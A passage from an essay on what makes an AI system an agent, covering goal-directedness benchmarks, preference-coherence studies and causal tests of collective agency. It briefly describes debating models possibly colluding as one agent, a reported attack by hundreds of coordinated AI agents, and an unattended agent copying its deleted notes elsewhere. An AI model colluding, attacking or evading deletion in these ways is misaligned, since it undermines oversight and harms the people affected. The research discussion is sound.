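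Timaite and Castelle think companies benefit from persuading people that their products are agents, because they may then be able to shift blame onto the product when something goes wrong. They prefer a system of social licensing, in which public institutions decide what a machine may do and who has to answer for it. California has already granted, and later withdrawn, permission for a self-driving car service.

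Barandiaran and Almendros reject the idea that convention could settle what these systems are. They have a point, since the booking agent would work the same way if everyone stopped blaming it. A community could decide to hold a weathervane responsible for the wind, but that would not help anyone predict how it moves. On Dennett's interpretive view, unlike the social one, an observer can test an ascribed goal by whether it predicts the system's behavior.

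Timaite and Castelle are persuasive about responsibility, which can't be found by examining a model's weights. But this doesn't support their stronger claim that it is incoherent to treat agency as a property of a system. An experimenter can test whether a system changes its policy when the consequences of its actions change, without asking whether anybody holds it accountable. The result may depend on which variables the experimenter chooses, as Abel and colleagues would insist, but it doesn't depend on social approval.

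### Goals from prompts and preferences from training

A traveller who asks an agent for a train ticket gives it a designer-assigned goal, in the broad sense that includes goals specified by users. Training could also leave a model with preferences that nobody specified, such as a tendency to favour one railway company. An experiment that supplies a goal in the prompt can measure how well the model pursues it, but can't show that the model had that goal before the prompt.

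Timaite and Castelle make a related criticism of research on deception. They describe an experiment in which the researcher prompted models with sentences of the form "You want to achieve X", where X involved deceiving someone. They object that such a prompt already treats the model as an agent obliged to follow instructions. A simpler problem is that any deception then serves a goal the experimenter provided.

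*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* also supplies the goal in the prompt. Its measure of how fully a model uses its abilities is

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual} - \text{random}}{\text{full use of abilities} - \text{random}}.$$

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices would give an average height of 15 centimetres, and full use of the model's measuring ability would give 17. If the model averages 16, its score is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

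The researchers had to estimate the middle figure, since nobody can observe a model making full use of its abilities. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and each measurement was slightly wrong, so a model could improve its estimate by measuring a block several times. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate heights and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts at the tower task with errors of that size, each time choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest.

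Another task was to divide blocks of known heights into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, the model also had to build the towers, while the software replaced 20 per cent of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupted the model with a passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined measuring, planning and building. The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks.

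Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities, particularly when they had to gather information. They often stopped measuring too early, although they did better when measuring was their only task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, and motivational prompts helped only somewhat. Much more capable models have appeared since, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems.

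The researchers interpret a low score as an unwillingness to use an ability. But combining several skills may be a separate skill, which tests of each part wouldn't measure. Someone who can juggle and can ride a bicycle may be willing to do both at once but unable to. A low score also wouldn't show what the model was pursuing instead. A model that stops measuring early might have learned to prefer short solutions, or it might have no competing preference.

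Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that the prompt didn't supply. They asked models to choose between pairs of described outcomes and checked whether a single scale of values could account for the choices. Their statistical model gives each outcome $x$ an average utility $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is then

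$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ converts a distance on the scale into a probability. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose A over B about 84 per cent of the time, B over C equally often, and A over C about 98 per cent of the time. If it actually preferred C to A, no such scale would fit its choices.

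Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices fitted a scale of this kind better. They concluded that coherent values emerge as models become more capable. If so, some of these preferences are goals, or at least the beginnings of goals, that nobody explicitly assigned.

The conclusion depends on whether the answers reflect something stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that the values a model appears to hold can change a great deal with the format of the questions. A forced choice can also give the appearance of a preference where there is none, because a model that has no preference between two outcomes still has to name one. The experimenter can detect a tendency to name the first option by reversing the order, but other answering habits may be harder to find.

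Even stable answers may express a preference for an outcome that the model does nothing to bring about, so an experimenter would need to give it tools and test whether it gives up something else to obtain that outcome. The preference may also belong to the character the model is playing and not to the model as a whole. If the same weights expressed opposite preferences when prompted to play a ruthless banker, it would be misleading to attribute either set to the weights. A preference that persisted across characters, wordings and tasks would be much better evidence of something that training had produced. It still wouldn't be the system's own goal in the organisational sense, because it need not contribute to the system's upkeep.

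### When several agents count as one

A group may pursue a goal that none of its members has. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose testing for this by comparing a detailed causal model, in which each member makes its own decisions, with a simpler one that treats the group as a single decision-maker. The simpler model is acceptable if experiments on the two models always give matching results.

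Let $y$ be a change to the mechanisms in the detailed model. A rule $\omega$ translates the change into the terms of the simpler model, and a rule $\tau$ does the same for the results. For every change that $\omega$ can translate, the test requires

$$P_{\text{detailed}}\big(\tau(V) \mid \text{change } y\big) = P_{\text{simple}}\big(V^* \mid \text{change } \omega(y)\big),$$

where $V$ and $V^*$ are the variables of the two models. The group counts as a collective agent if, in the simpler model, its policy is also a rational response to some goal. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude trivial cases, in which the group's policy never changes. Without this requirement, any group would qualify as an agent that is indifferent to everything.

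They use the test to explain the actor-critic system, which Kenton and colleagues treated as two agents but suspected could also be viewed as a single agent. Suppose action 0 leads to state 1 with probability 0.2, action 1 leads there with probability 0.7, and both otherwise lead to state 0. State 1 gives a reward with probability 0.9 and state 0 with probability 0.1. The critic predicts a reward of 0.26 for action 0 and 0.66 for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1. If the experimenter swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor chooses action 0.

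A single reward-seeking agent would make the same choice in both cases. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for every setting of the states and rewards, so the simpler, single-agent model is valid. Kenton and colleagues had proposed such a model without justifying it. But the single-agent model cannot represent a change to the critic itself. If someone made the critic give false predictions, the actor would follow them, and the model would no longer predict the actor's choice.

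Individuals can share a goal without forming a single agent. In a simplified version of another of their examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each gets a payoff of 2 if both choose 1, a payoff of 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent controlling both choices would choose 1 for both. But if two separate agents have both settled on 0, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may stay there. They therefore don't count as a collective agent if rationality means only responding as well as possible to what the other does, but they do if each can assume that the other will follow its lead.

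Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain technical conditions, if no member of a group changes its policy when anything else changes, the group is a collective agent only in the trivial sense. Like the test of policy adaptation, this result concerns how policies respond to changed mechanisms, so combining several fixed policies isn't enough to form a nontrivial collective agent.

In a larger example, the researchers simulated 1,000 citizens in five countries voting on how much their country should pollute. Citizens gained from their own country's pollution but suffered from the world total. The researchers changed how much citizens valued pollution and tried to predict the result by treating each country as a single agent. They trained a neural network on 1,000 such changes to translate changes in the citizens into changes in the countries' goals, then tested it on 500 others.

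| Voting method | Error when countries are agents | Error if nothing is assumed to change | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments that encourage honest reporting, followed by the choice with the highest total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One randomly selected citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that countries using the first two methods are well described as agents. For the first method, they knew this beforehand, because adding up the citizens' benefits gives a formula of exactly the kind they assumed for countries. The result for the median vote is more interesting but also less secure. In their model, a country's pollution is

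$$q_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{2} - \delta_c Q,$$

where $Q$ is the world total, $\alpha_c$ describes how much the country wants to pollute, and $\delta_c$ how strongly it responds to the total. Whatever the five countries do, setting $\alpha_c = 2(q_c + \delta_c Q)$ makes the equation true. The network could choose every $\alpha_c$ after seeing the changes to all 1,000 citizens, so it could fit any predictable voting method this way. Its success may show that median votes are predictable without showing that each country has a goal.

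This is the familiar problem that every behaviour fits some goal, applied to a group. One remedy would be to let each country's $\alpha_c$ depend only on changes to its own citizens, then test whether the model predicts how the country responds to changes elsewhere. The third method's failure is also hard to interpret, because nobody can predict which citizen a random draw will select. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and let the restrictions on $\omega$ depend on the context.

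One proposal is to test whether a group of language-model agents acts as a single agent. In AI safety by debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides so that a judge can find the truth. The method relies on the models being opponents and could fail if they acted as one agent with some other objective. A researcher might change what each debater gains from winning and see whether a single shared goal predicts their joint response.

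In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents acted together in an attack on the company Hugging Face, according to an account that the evaluation organisation METR published in August. Whether they were one agent in Jørgensen and colleagues' sense depends on whether a single goal predicted how the group's behaviour would change in other circumstances, not on how many took part.

### An agent with a memory and no task

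Suppose the traveller reaches Vienna but forgets to switch off the booking agent. Every hour, a timer starts the model, which reads its notes, writes any commands for its browser, and updates its notes. Nobody gives it another task. After a few weeks, it is still visiting the railway's website and recording the latest fare.

No source used here discusses this exact case. In the table, "application" marks a verdict obtained by applying an account to it.

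| Account | Boundary | Is it an agent? | Evidence needed | Origin of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful interpretation | The observer chooses it, probably the model with its notes and tools | Yes, if a goal predicts its behaviour better than a simple routine does | Its behaviour in new situations where the two predictions differ | Application |
| Sensitivity to consequences | It depends on the variables in the causal model | Yes, if the notes count as part of its policy and it adapts; otherwise the agent is the training process | Repeated trials with altered consequences | Application |
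| Self-maintaining organisation | It has none of its own | No | Parts that its own activity has to maintain | Barandiaran and Almendros for language models in general; application to this case |
| Statistical or causal structure | Possibly the messages between the software and the outside world | A boundary alone doesn't settle this | Complete records from both sides of the boundary | Application |

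On the interpretive account, the obvious goal to attribute to the agent is keeping a complete record of fares. The agent might instead be following a routine, "add the current fare below the last one", as a system trained to continue text might easily do. To test between these explanations, an observer could delete three days from the record and leave an archive of old fares on the website. If the agent looks up the missing fares, that is evidence for the goal, which predicts the lookup when the routine doesn't. The evidence would be weaker if the notes already contained an example of filling a gap, because continuing the pattern would then lead to the same action.

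To apply the causal test, an experimenter could delete the whole record every night. Suppose the agent discovers the deletions and, after several nights, starts saving copies elsewhere. Its weights haven't changed, but its notes and behavior have. If the notes are part of the policy, the policy has adapted, but if they are only an input, the agent has followed one fixed policy all along, and only training could have produced a different one. The experimenter also needs a control in which the copies disappear wherever the agent saves them. If the agent keeps saving copies in the same way after many nights, it probably wasn't doing so to preserve the record.

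On the organisational account, the notes and the hourly checks may sustain one another, but the weights, the computer and the timer don't depend on them. The agent would come closer to meeting the account if it sold its fare data and used the money to rent its computer, because it would then stop running if it stopped doing its job. Even so, the weights and the notes would survive on a disk, and someone could restart the agent unchanged a year later. Barandiaran and Almendros would presumably still deny that it had norms of its own, since its activity would pay for its operation without producing or repairing the things that make it work.

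A Markov blanket seems easier to find here than it was for a cell, because the software can record everything the agent receives or sends, but the agent's memory complicates the search. Suppose this hour's message from the website is blank because of a fault. The agent's notes still contain the fare from an hour ago, 40 euros, which is good evidence about the fare now. The inside and the outside therefore remain correlated even when an observer knows the current message, so that message isn't a blanket. Including all the earlier messages would give the observer a better candidate for the boundary, but a program that merely stored fares would have the same boundary.
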